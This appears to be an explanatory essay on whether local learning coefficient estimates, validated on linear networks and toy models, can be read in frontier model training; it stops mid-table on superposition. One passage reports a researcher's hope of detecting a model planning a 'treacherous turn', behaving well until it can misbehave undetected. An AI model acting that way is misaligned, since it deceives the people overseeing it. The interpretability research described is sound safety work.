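# Whether learning-coefficient checks in small networks justify reading the coefficient in frontier model training

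## The learning coefficient and the step from small networks to large ones

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how complex a trained neural network's solution to its task is. The lower λ is, the more weight settings near the trained one perform almost as well. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students developed. Nobody can compute λ exactly for most networks, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) gives a procedure that estimates it by sampling and runs on networks with up to a hundred million weights.

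Some AI safety researchers want to compute that estimate repeatedly while a large language model trains, plot it against training time, and use the curve to tell when the model changed internally and perhaps what it learned. They have tested this mainly on small networks, because they could check the results against answers that were already known. No such answers exist for the largest commercial models, and researchers disagree about whether success on small networks justifies reading the curve of a large one.

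### What researchers can know about a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Engineers train the network with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During training they save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. An LLC curve requires an estimate at each of a series of checkpoints. The developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, usually keep both the weights and the checkpoints private.

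The loss measures how well a network performs, but it doesn't show how the network works. To find out, researchers reverse-engineer the network by looking for parts that work together, disabling or altering them, and checking whether a particular ability disappears. A circuit is a set of components that such experiments have tied to an identifiable computation.

In modular addition, a common example, a small network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime, such as 53. It can memorise the table of answers, but it can also learn a general method that places the numbers around circles and adds them by combining angles. Researchers have found these circular circuits and can count them and disable them one at a time.

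Ground truth here means anything that people know about a network independently of the LLC. For some very simple networks, it is the exact value of λ, derived mathematically. For others, like the modular addition network, it is a list of circuits. Nobody has an exact λ or a list of circuits for a frontier model as a whole.

### How fast the good parameters run out

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. That works only if every change in the parameters changes the model's behaviour, and in neural networks many changes do not. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the weights going into the unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's outputs the same. A model in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour is called singular.

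Every such network has this rescaling freedom, whatever it has learned, so the rescaling would be a technicality if it were the only freedom. The theory becomes interesting because different solutions to the same task leave different amounts and kinds of freedom. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, made this point in a May 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

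The coefficient puts a number on that freedom. Take a trained network with parameters w\*, at a point where every small step raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance ε, and write V(ε) for the volume of nearby parameter settings that stay within the tolerance. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume. Lau and colleagues define λ by the rate:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

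Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number of at least 1. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. In that case, λ is also the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

Three losses, each with two parameters, show how this works. All have a minimum of zero at (0, 0), and "nearby" can mean the square where both parameters are between −1 and 1.

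For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the exponent λ is 1.

When the loss is w₁², the parameter w₂ has no effect. The loss is below ε when w₁ lies between −√ε and √ε, for any w₂ in the square. These points form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

For w₁⁴, the condition on w₁ loosens to the range between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The strip now has area 4ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4.

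| Loss | Area within ε | λ | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| w₁² | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| w₁⁴ | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1.26 | 0.40 |

Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 removes 99 per cent of the area in the first case, 90 per cent in the second and about two thirds in the third. All three cases have two parameters, so counting parameters cannot distinguish them.

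The first loss is the textbook regular case, where λ is half the number of parameters. On the AXRP podcast, Murfet gave a slightly more general rule of thumb. If the loss near the minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. A loss with ten parameters but only eight squares therefore has λ = 4.

That rule fails for the quartic loss. Its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so counting curved directions gives zero, yet w₁ still affects the loss and contributes 1/4 to λ. Second derivatives of exactly zero are common in neural networks, although Alice, one of the two fictional speakers in Järviniemi's (2024) *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, considers them too unlikely to worry about.

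The logarithmic factor appears when directions that leave the loss unchanged cross. With the loss w₁²w₂², moving either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, but moving both raises it. The low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, with area 2√ε · (−log ε) + 4√ε. So λ is 1/2, as for w₁², but m is 2. Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with a similar loss, w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4.

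λ stays the same under a smooth, reversible change of parameters, so two ways of writing essentially the same model have the same λ. It does depend on the data, because the loss is an average over a set of examples. The same weights can have one coefficient on computer code and a different one on ordinary prose.

### Why a low value counts as simple

The word "complexity" comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a spread of belief over all parameter settings and updates it as examples arrive. How much belief ends up around a solution w\* depends on a quantity called the free energy, and lower free energy means more belief. Watanabe's theory gives its leading terms after n examples as

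F ≈ n · L(w\*) + λ · log n

where L is the loss. The first term charges a solution for its errors, the second for its complexity. The charge for errors grows in proportion to n and the charge for complexity far more slowly, so the balance shifts as data accumulates.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. After 1,000 examples, A has a free energy of about 569 and B about 628, so A is favored. After 100,000 examples, B is favored by a wide margin. Belief shifts from A to B fairly abruptly at around 9,100 examples, a jump the theory calls a phase transition. Because λ rises from 10 to 20 in the process, the example shows where the idea comes from that tracking λ can reveal when a network changes how it solves a problem.

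Large networks, however, are trained by gradient descent, which moves a single parameter setting step by step. The formula describes Bayesian updating, in which an ideal reasoner weighs every parameter setting at once and n counts the examples it has seen. Murfet told AXRP that the step from Bayesian updating to gradient descent currently lacks a rigorous justification, and he treats it as a prediction to be tested by experiment. He also pointed out that the formula leaves out lower-order terms, which could in principle spoil the jumps even in toy systems. These two gaps explain why so much depends on test cases.

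### How the estimate works

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with a million dimensions. Lau and colleagues replace it with an average that a computer can approximate:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L(w)] − L(w\*) ), with β = 1/log n

The hat marks an estimate, which may differ from the true λ. L(w\*) is the loss of the trained network on its training data, and E[L(w)] is the average loss of many copies of the network with slightly disturbed weights. The more the disturbance raises the loss, the larger λ̂ is. A solution with a small λ̂ counts as simple.

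What counts as a fair disturbance is the delicate part. The procedure draws each copy w with a probability proportional to

exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖² )

and the three settings n, β and γ control the draw.

The number of training examples, n, sets how heavily a rise in loss counts against a copy. With more examples, the copies stay closer to the bottom of the valley, much as they would with a smaller ε.

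The inverse temperature, β, weakens that penalty so that the copies can spread out. It is set to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that the average loss at this temperature matches the free energy in its leading terms. For a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so the penalty acts at about a fourteenth of its full strength.

The localisation strength, γ, works like a spring that ties every copy to w\*. Without it, the copies could drift along a free direction towards another solution, and the average would no longer describe the region around w\*.

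A program generates the copies by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. It starts at w\* and takes steps like ordinary training steps on small batches, but adds the pull of the spring and random noise to each one. It discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts L(w\*) and multiplies the difference by nβ. One sample takes about as much computation as one training step.

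The formula gives the correct learning coefficients for the three small losses. Without the spring term, the average of w₁² + w₂² over the copies is 1/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1. The average is 1/(2nβ) for w₁², which gives 1/2, and 1/(4nβ) for w₁⁴, which gives 1/4.

With the spring on, the estimate for w₁² becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ). For a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a γ of 100 makes no visible difference, while a γ of 145,000 cuts the estimate to half its correct value. In a real network, some directions are far steeper than others, and the same γ can barely affect the contribution of the steep ones while suppressing that of the shallow ones. The estimate therefore depends on the γ that the researcher chooses.

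### Four links between a small network and a frontier curve

Suppose an LLC curve agrees with the known facts about a small network, and someone then computes a curve for a frontier model and interprets it. The argument that the small-network result justifies this interpretation has four steps.

Link 1: The estimate λ̂ tracks the true coefficient λ.

Link 2: λ tracks the internal structure of the network, so that when the circuits change, λ changes.

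Link 3: Both of these still hold in a network that is very much larger than the ones in which researchers checked them.

Link 4: A given feature of the curve, such as a rise, a bend or a plateau, then has a given meaning.

People can test link 1 only where they know the true λ. Lau and colleagues report close agreement in linear networks, whose coefficients are known from theory. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, they say they cannot calibrate their values, and they advise comparing networks that differ in only one respect. Even the small cases are disputed. According to the online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory's predictions for λ̂ fail even to first order, with modular addition as one example.

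Link 2 relies heavily on a single number, λ. The losses w₁² and w₁²w₂² have low-loss regions of quite different shapes, but λ is 1/2 for both. Similarly, a network might replace one circuit with another of equal complexity without changing λ. A change in λ is therefore stronger evidence that something changed in the network than a constant λ is that nothing did.

Scaling up poses a problem besides the extra computation. Murfet guessed on the AXRP podcast that a very large model learns many unrelated things at once. One part may be reorganising while another steadily memorises the names of American presidents, and the steady progress hides the pause that would otherwise mark the reorganisation. If so, most changes involve only some of the weights or some of the data, and changes across the whole model are rare. He said it was unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large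 models at all.

Link 4 can fail even when the other three hold, because the estimated coefficient can change for several reasons. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on a standard set of small images, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. An analyst who sees the estimate fall in the middle of a run therefore has to rule out that the engineers changed one of these training settings.

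How much of this chain a person needs depends on which conclusion they want to draw. People draw three different conclusions and sometimes confuse them.

The *complexity reading* treats the height of the curve as a measure of how complex the whole solution is. It doesn't involve circuits, so it doesn't need link 2. But it depends even more on link 1 holding at full scale, because the height can't be used if the estimate is off by an unknown factor. The weaker claim that a model is more complex at one checkpoint than at another requires only that the estimates be in the right order.

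Reading λ as a complexity is also harder to justify in the middle of training, because the definition of λ assumes a local minimum and the model is not at one. Alice raises this problem in *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, but she and Bob run out of time before he answers. An estimate from such a checkpoint still measures how the loss responds to perturbations, but the theorem that justifies reading it as a complexity does not strictly apply.

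The *stage reading* involves weaker claims about the coefficient's value and stronger claims about the network's structure. It treats a bend or plateau in the estimated coefficient as a sign that the inside of the network changed, without specifying how, and the stretch between two such features as a training stage. The estimate can be wrong by a constant factor, as long as the error doesn't shift during training. Links 2 and 3 become essential, but the stage reading needs only the weakest version of link 4, in which a bend marks some internal change.

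Under the *circuit reading*, a feature of the curve is a sign that one particular circuit formed. This reading needs links 2, 3 and 4 in their strongest form, and an estimate accurate enough that the feature is not a sampling artefact. A curve for the whole network mixes the effects of all its components and all kinds of text, so researchers who hope for a circuit reading usually narrow the measurement. They estimate the coefficient for one component with all other weights frozen, or they compute the loss on one kind of text. The result, a restricted LLC, can show where a change took place or which data it concerned, but an experimenter still has to find out by other means which computation the change produced.

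Murfet told AXRP that the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, and that he has more confidence in the changes. He thus gives up most of link 1 and keeps link 2 for differences. That badly weakens the complexity reading but leaves the stage reading viable. However, accuracy in linear networks, the best-tested part of the programme, then supports the stage reading only indirectly. Direct support has to come from networks in which someone has checked the stages separately.

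### Where people take the step

Many researchers rely on this argument, but few set it out step by step. In an early example, at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, a team ran the estimator on modular addition networks that had learned the general method and on others that could only memorise. λ̂ grew in proportion to the prime in the first group and roughly with its square in the second. The estimates were within a factor of two of the theoretical values for an idealised network. From this the team concluded that similar sampling should be able to tell different kinds of generalisation apart in networks of industrial size. That is a very large extrapolation, because the networks had at most a few thousand neurons and their task was highly symmetric, with a finite list of possible questions. The team warned that the symmetry might keep the results from carrying over.

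In *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, Bob concludes from this finding that one can learn about generalisation without testing a model on new inputs. That is fair for modular addition, because the experimenters already knew which networks memorised and what λ should be in each case. Researchers know neither of these things about a language model, so they cannot tell from a value of λ̂ alone whether the model is memorising or generalising.

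Jesse Hoogland works at Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to singular learning theory and its use in AI safety. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), he said he hoped that, with better theory and tools, singular learning theory would "someday" help determine when a benchmark predicts how a model will behave in use, and whether one can detect that a model is planning a treacherous turn, meaning that it behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. Detecting such a plan requires more than any of the three readings, since one would have to know what the circuit is for as well as that it formed. Lau and colleagues name a nearer goal, detecting phase transitions and abilities that emerge during training, which is a stage reading.

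Murfet gives the most explicit account of moving from small networks to larger ones, drawing on his own group's work. In linear networks, the theory determines where λ must jump during training, and the estimate jumped there. He told AXRP that the estimate also changes in ways that indicate changes in internal structure in language models with three million parameters and, in preliminary work, in the 160-million-parameter GPT-2 Small. He added that his group has "basically no idea" whether the values are accurate for language models. He saw no way to establish this for larger models without fundamental advances in the theory, which he did not expect soon.

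His group therefore treats its experiments as validation. To show that the estimate can run at scale and reflects something real, the group picks networks whose stages of development researchers can confirm by other methods. Critics reply that nobody needs the estimate for these networks, because the other methods already work there.

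## Linear networks whose true coefficient can be calculated

Link 1 can only be tested on networks whose λ is known, and the only large ones are deep linear networks. These multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinearity such as ReLU in between. The matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't. But infinitely many combinations of layer matrices give the same product, which makes the network singular. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula that gives λ for any number of layers of any width.

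### The smallest case by hand

A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight weights, four in a matrix B that acts first and four in a matrix A. If the network is trained to reproduce a target matrix M, and the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal size, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of AB − M, up to a constant factor.

The answer depends on the rank of M, which is the number of independent directions that M passes on to the output. The zero matrix has rank 0, and a 2×2 matrix that loses no information has rank 2. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate Aoyagi's formula in full. For two layers of equal width d and a target of rank r, it simplifies to

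λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (3k² + δ)/8, with k = d − r

where δ is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. With d = 2 this gives:

| Rank of the target | First term | Second term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12/8 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 4/8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A regular model with eight parameters would have λ = 4 in every row.

One can recover these values by counting the conditions a solution has to meet, since each independent condition contributes one square to the loss and so 1/2 to λ. For a target of rank 2, AB has to match four numbers, so λ = 4/2 = 2, and the other four directions in weight space are free. For the zero target, three conditions are enough. One makes A map some direction to zero, and two more confine the two columns of B to that direction, so λ = 3/2.

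The zero target also has solutions with a higher coefficient. If B is zero and A is invertible, any change to B's four entries raises the loss, so λ is 2 there. Aoyagi's formula gives only the smallest λ among a task's perfect solutions.

A network's structure can change while λ stays the same. In the table, a network whose product matrix goes from rank 1 to rank 2 has learned to pass on a new direction, but λ is 2 at both ranks.

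### Tests with up to a hundred million parameters

Lau and colleagues generated linear networks in six size classes. They drew the number of layers and the widths from a fixed range, filled the matrices with random numbers, and reduced about half of the matrices to a random rank. Each network produced its own training data, so its weights solved the task perfectly. Starting from these weights, they ran SGLD and compared λ̂ with Aoyagi's value.

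| Parameters (approx.) | Layers | Widths | Training examples | SGLD steps | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

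In their plots, the estimates follow the exact values up to the largest class. They repeated the test at weights found by ordinary training, and the estimates stayed accurate. This second test is closer to real use, where nobody knows a perfect solution in advance and the same data are used both to find the weights and to measure λ̂.

Lau and colleagues show the errors only as plots and give no average. The number of runs depended on the available computing power and on how many runs failed because the sampled weights grew too large for the computer to represent. Lau and colleagues do not separate these two causes, so readers can't tell from the 54 runs in the largest class how often the estimator fails at that size.

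Lau and colleagues measured λ̂ at a randomly chosen solution but compared it with the smallest λ of any solution. They expected the difference to be small but said they did not know. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this smallest λ is only a lower bound on the correct value at the chosen solution. In the 2×2 example with the zero target, a perfect estimator started where B is zero would return 2, which would look like an error of a third when compared with 3/2. An estimate that matches the smallest λ exactly could also be too low. The agreement is still strong evidence that λ̂ is in the right range, since a regular model would have values far above Aoyagi's.

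*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), an earlier report of the same tests, also includes a small ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs. Nobody knows this network's true λ, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with an older, slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that small batches do little harm in that network, but both samplers could still be wrong. Furman and Lau, like Murfet, see no way to settle how accurate λ̂ is in nonlinear networks until the mathematics advances.

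### A stricter benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the ambiguity about the comparison value by constructing solutions whose own λ they could calculate. In their "special" solutions, every layer has the same low rank as the target, and λ is at its minimum. In their "generic" solutions, the ranks of the layers vary and λ is usually higher. Calculating λ for a generic solution requires a search over whole-number matrices that soon becomes too large, so the tests on generic solutions stop at about 10,000 parameters, while those on special solutions go up to 100 million.

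They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. Two of these, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients. Every sampler reached an average error of about zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs crashed at the step sizes where it was accurate. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less, although their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million. They were also better at ranking pairs of networks by complexity, which is all that many applications need. Ranking became reliable at smaller step sizes than those needed for accurate estimates.

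The errors depended on the kind of solution. In the smaller networks, SGLD underestimated λ at special solutions and was accurate at generic ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. The error can therefore change during training, which matters when λ is used to identify training stages. If a network moves from a highly degenerate solution to a less degenerate one, the true λ rises, and either error exaggerates the rise. A real change would probably still show up in the curve, but its size would be unreliable.

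Linear networks also lack some of the degeneracy that the theory covers. Their λ is always half the number of independent conditions, as in the 2×2 example. In general, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w₁⁴ imposes one condition, w₁ = 0, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that extrapolations from linear networks must account for this. An estimator could pass all these tests and still estimate λ poorly on a network with many quartic directions.

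### Why no theorem guarantees the estimate

Proofs that SGLD samples correctly rely on conditions that linear networks with more than one layer violate. Some proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled, and others limit its growth in a similar way. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows in proportion to distance only when N is 1, the one case without degeneracy.

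For example, a single weight with loss w⁴ has gradient 4w³. If each step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.96 and continues towards zero, but one that starts at 10 jumps to −30, then to 1,050, and diverges. The random noise that SGLD adds at every step can eventually carry a weight from the region where it converges into the region where it diverges.

The theory has a second gap. The theorem that λ̂ approaches λ as the data grow assumes that the copies stay inside a bounded neighbourhood of w\*, but the spring only discourages them from leaving. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the limit is the same for suitable values of γ, and leave the proof to later work. Nobody has therefore explained the experimental success in linear networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list this as an open problem.

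Without a guarantee, a researcher has to rely on tuning. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the copies don't spread out in the time allowed and λ̂ comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate λ̂ or crash the run. They recommend watching the loss during sampling until it is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They also recommend calculating how often a more exact sampler would have accepted the steps, and aiming for 90 to 95 per cent. They had to cut the step size by a factor of 25 between their smallest size class and their largest.

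This advice comes mostly from experience with linear networks, where researchers could compare the estimate with the true coefficient. In a language model, the only available checks are a flat loss and a high acceptance rate. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both kinds of sampler on a four-layer language model with no known λ. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training and failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and could return plausible but wrong values without warning.

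### Temperature as a resolution setting

The inverse temperature β can change what λ̂ measures even when the sampler works perfectly. Later experimenters often replaced the setting of 1/log n with values at which SGLD behaves better, and Watanabe's theorem allows any constant divided by log n. The constant makes no difference in the limit of infinite data, but it can make a large difference with a finite dataset.

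Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, work out what the setting does in language models. They break the statistics of text into patterns called modes and rank them by strength. For a table of how often each word follows each other word, they do this with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern's strength is its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. Under assumptions about how weakly the model's gradients respond to weak modes, they prove that deleting every mode below a threshold hardly changes λ̂.

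The estimate therefore describes the model's fit to a simplified version of the data that lacks the faint patterns. Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a "resolution dial". At a high β, a small rise in loss is enough to exclude a copy, so fainter patterns affect the result. A half-trained model is not at a minimum of the loss on its real data, but it may be near a minimum of the loss on the simplified data, and then λ̂ can be stable and meaningful. In that case, however, λ̂ no longer estimates the λ that the definition assigns to the network on its real data.

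Furman and Lau trained linear networks with five inputs and five outputs from very small random weights. Such networks learn in steps, in which the loss stays flat for a while and then drops as the network learns another direction of the target. With each drop, the rank of the product of the weight matrices rises by about one. To estimate the learning coefficient at each checkpoint, Furman and Lau used the network's own outputs as the data, so that the current weights fit perfectly. The estimate, λ̂, rose each time the loss dropped.

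The exact λ, however, is 12.5 throughout training. A product of matrices that started from random weights practically never has a singular value of exactly zero, only very small ones, so the 5×5 product has full rank at every checkpoint and its 25 entries impose 25 conditions. The jumps that Murfet described on the AXRP podcast occur in an idealised network whose unlearned directions are exactly zero. λ̂ reflected the number of directions large enough to matter at the chosen settings. Furman and Lau used only 100 sampling steps per checkpoint, a hundredth of the shortest run in the accuracy tests, which makes it even less likely that they measured the exact coefficient.

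This supports the stage reading, since the rises came when the network really changed. However, as Furman and Lau note, the training loss already shows these changes.

### Vaintrob's objection

In the 2025 essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that this gap between λ and λ̂ is normal in real networks. He accepts that, for a fixed network, singular learning theory gives the exact answer for Bayesian learning once there is enough data. But he says real networks never reach that point, and he calls the appeal to mathematical correctness "true but boring" for realistic models.

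His first reason is that the theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. His second is that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count. He concedes that worst cases prove little by themselves, because many complicated systems behave much better than their worst case.

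The other reason is that the theory requires exact zeros. Almost any small change to a loss function destroys its interesting singularities and leaves only the freedoms built into the architecture, such as rescaling. Approximating a smooth function with a network, or rounding numbers on a computer, is enough to do this.

In the 2×2 network, λ is 3/2 when the target is zero. If both of the target's singular values are 0.01 instead of 0, the target has rank 2 and λ is 2. But this target is so close to zero that a small dataset cannot distinguish the two. If the noise in each output has a variance of 1, the average evidence favors the true target over zero by a factor of only about 1.1 after 1,000 examples, about 2.7 after 10,000, and about 22,000 after 100,000.

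This matches Vaintrob's condition, which requires n to be much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value, here 1/0.01² = 10,000. The volume of good weights behaves the same way, shrinking like ε^(3/2) while the tolerance ε is well above 0.0001 and like ε² only once ε is well below that. The estimator needs even more data than the condition suggests. At β = 1/log n, it takes about 117,000 examples to make the penalty as strong as 10,000 would at β = 1.

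If there is one clear gap between the large and small singular values, a researcher can still choose a resolution inside the gap and treat the small values as zero. Vaintrob's main example has no gap. He considers LoRA, a method that approximates a large weight matrix by the product of two narrower ones. This product is a two-layer linear network whose target is the large matrix. He reports that in real models most singular values of the weight matrices fall off roughly as a power law, with the i-th about i^(−α) and α around 0.3 to 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 100th singular value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579, so no amount of data would make the first detectable but not the second.

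Vaintrob compared the exact Bayesian answer for such a matrix with the singular prediction obtained by setting every value beyond some cutoff to zero. He reports that the prediction fails to first order at any cutoff, and that even the predicted rate at which the free energy grows with n is wrong. He considers this example particularly damaging, but he omits most of the mathematics and says he plans to write it up more carefully. He also suggests the example may be less damaging if the singular values that depart from the power law make the important contribution, or if LoRA is a poor model of learning in general.

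The tests in linear networks don't answer this objection, because their designers built in the exact zeros. Hitchcock and Hoogland's special solutions have singular values that are either exactly zero or between about 0.37 and 2.7. Their benchmark shows that samplers can find λ when the theory's assumptions hold. A similar benchmark with power-law targets would show how λ̂ behaves when those assumptions fail, and the exact formula that Vaintrob mentions could give the correct values for two-layer networks.

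His other example is modular addition, trained with a squared-error loss. The example relies on a mean-field calculation, a physics method that replaces the interactions of many parts with their average effect. In this calculation, each neuron's weights are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and the network's answers are approximately correct because the errors of many neurons average out. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm the calculation's predictions for the free energy and λ̂.

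The calculation involves no singularity. To first order, the free energy behaves as if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom. The leading term is a numerical integral over the distribution of weights and is not a rational number, whereas singular learning theory always gives a rational λ. The calculation holds as long as n stays below an exponential function of the number of neurons, which covers any dataset one could use for this task. If it is right, singular learning theory, on which the estimator is based, does not explain the λ̂ of a network that researchers have analyzed circuit by circuit.

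### Which readings survive

Vaintrob still sees value in the measurements. He and Nina Panickssery found in modular addition that λ̂ tracks the description length of what the network learned, and he praises Timaeus's experiments. But he objects to the explanation, and would rather describe λ̂ thermodynamically, as a heat capacity. If 1/(nβ) is treated as a temperature, λ̂ is the extra loss of the disturbed copies divided by that temperature. This quantity exists for any network at any checkpoint, with or without singularities.

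Chen and Murfet's result answers part of his objection. If λ̂ measures the fit to simplified data, small singular values don't have to be exactly zero to count as zeros. But their argument works best when there is a gap in the singular values near the threshold. For a power law with α = 0.4, raising nβ tenfold increases the number of singular values above the threshold about eighteenfold, so the simplified data keep changing as nβ rises. An experimenter can check for a gap by repeating the estimate at several temperatures. If λ̂ stays level over a wide range, there is probably a gap, and the value reflects something about the network. If λ̂ drifts, the height of the curve also depends on the choice of temperature. Vaintrob suspects that λ̂ would drift in most of the published cases.

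This weakens the complexity reading most. A statement such as "this model has a coefficient of 5,000" means little without the temperature, and the accuracy tests in linear networks cannot make it meaningful for networks without exact zeros. Two checkpoints can still be compared if both estimates use the same n, β, γ and step size, but the comparison holds only at that resolution. At another temperature the order could be different, because one model might have few strong patterns and many faint ones.

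The stage reading is little affected, because it needs only a quantity that changes when the network changes, and a heat capacity can do that as well as an exact λ. However, a change that involves only faint patterns, those below the threshold, will not show up on the curve, even if it matters to someone worried about rare behaviour.

None of this supports the circuit reading. The only structure researchers tracked in these networks is the rank of the product matrix, and we cannot tell from a higher λ̂ which direction the network has just learned.

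## The toy model of superposition

Linear networks have an exact λ but hardly any structure to compare it with. The weights of the toy model of superposition can be drawn as six arrows, which makes its structure easy to see, and for some of its solutions λ can be worked out exactly by counting. Unlike linear networks, the model also contains a ReLU.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* to show how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a person's name in a text. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature partly activates others. Interference does little damage if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two sparse features are seldom active together.

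### Six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six features and two hidden units. Each input is a list of six numbers. One of them lies between 0 and 1 and the rest are zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has six columns of two numbers each, so each feature i corresponds to an arrow Wᵢ in the plane. With the six biases in b, which are constants added before the ReLU, the model has 18 parameters. When only feature i is active, at strength μ, output j is ReLU(μ · (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ). The product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive if the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, zero at a right angle and negative at wider angles.

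Suppose four arrows of length 1 point north, east, south and west, with biases of zero. If the north feature is active at 0.6, its output is 0.6. The east and west outputs are zero because their arrows are at right angles to the north arrow, and the south output would be −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero. Four features therefore fit into two dimensions without error. The other two features have no arrow, so their outputs stay at zero, and the average loss is 0.111.

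Five arrows cannot be arranged to avoid interference in this way. In the pentagon solution, the arrows have length 1.17, stand 72 degrees apart and have biases of −0.28. A feature at full strength gives 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each of its two neighbours, instead of 1 and 0. The negative bias removes the interference when the active feature is below two thirds of full strength, but it also sets the output to zero for any feature weaker than about 0.21. These errors add less to the loss than ignoring the fifth feature would, so the loss drops to 0.069. The hexagon has the lowest loss in the catalogue, 0.048.

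These polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training slows or stops. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of them for six features. Many are damaged squares, in which a large negative bias permanently switches off one or more corners.

### Which polygon has which coefficient

For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of conditions a solution has to meet, as in linear networks. The hexagon's loss stays the same only when all six arrows turn together, which leaves 17 conditions on 18 parameters, so λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow can also have any direction and any small length, and its bias can take any sufficiently negative value. These three extra degrees of freedom leave 14 conditions, so λ = 7.

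In one variant of the pentagon, the sixth bias is exactly 1/12, so the network's output for the sixth feature is always that feature's average value. This fixes the bias at that value and the sixth arrow at zero, and λ goes back up to 8.5.

| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimate λ̂ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.111 | unknown | 5.3 (0.04) |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
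| Pentagon with constant sixth output | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

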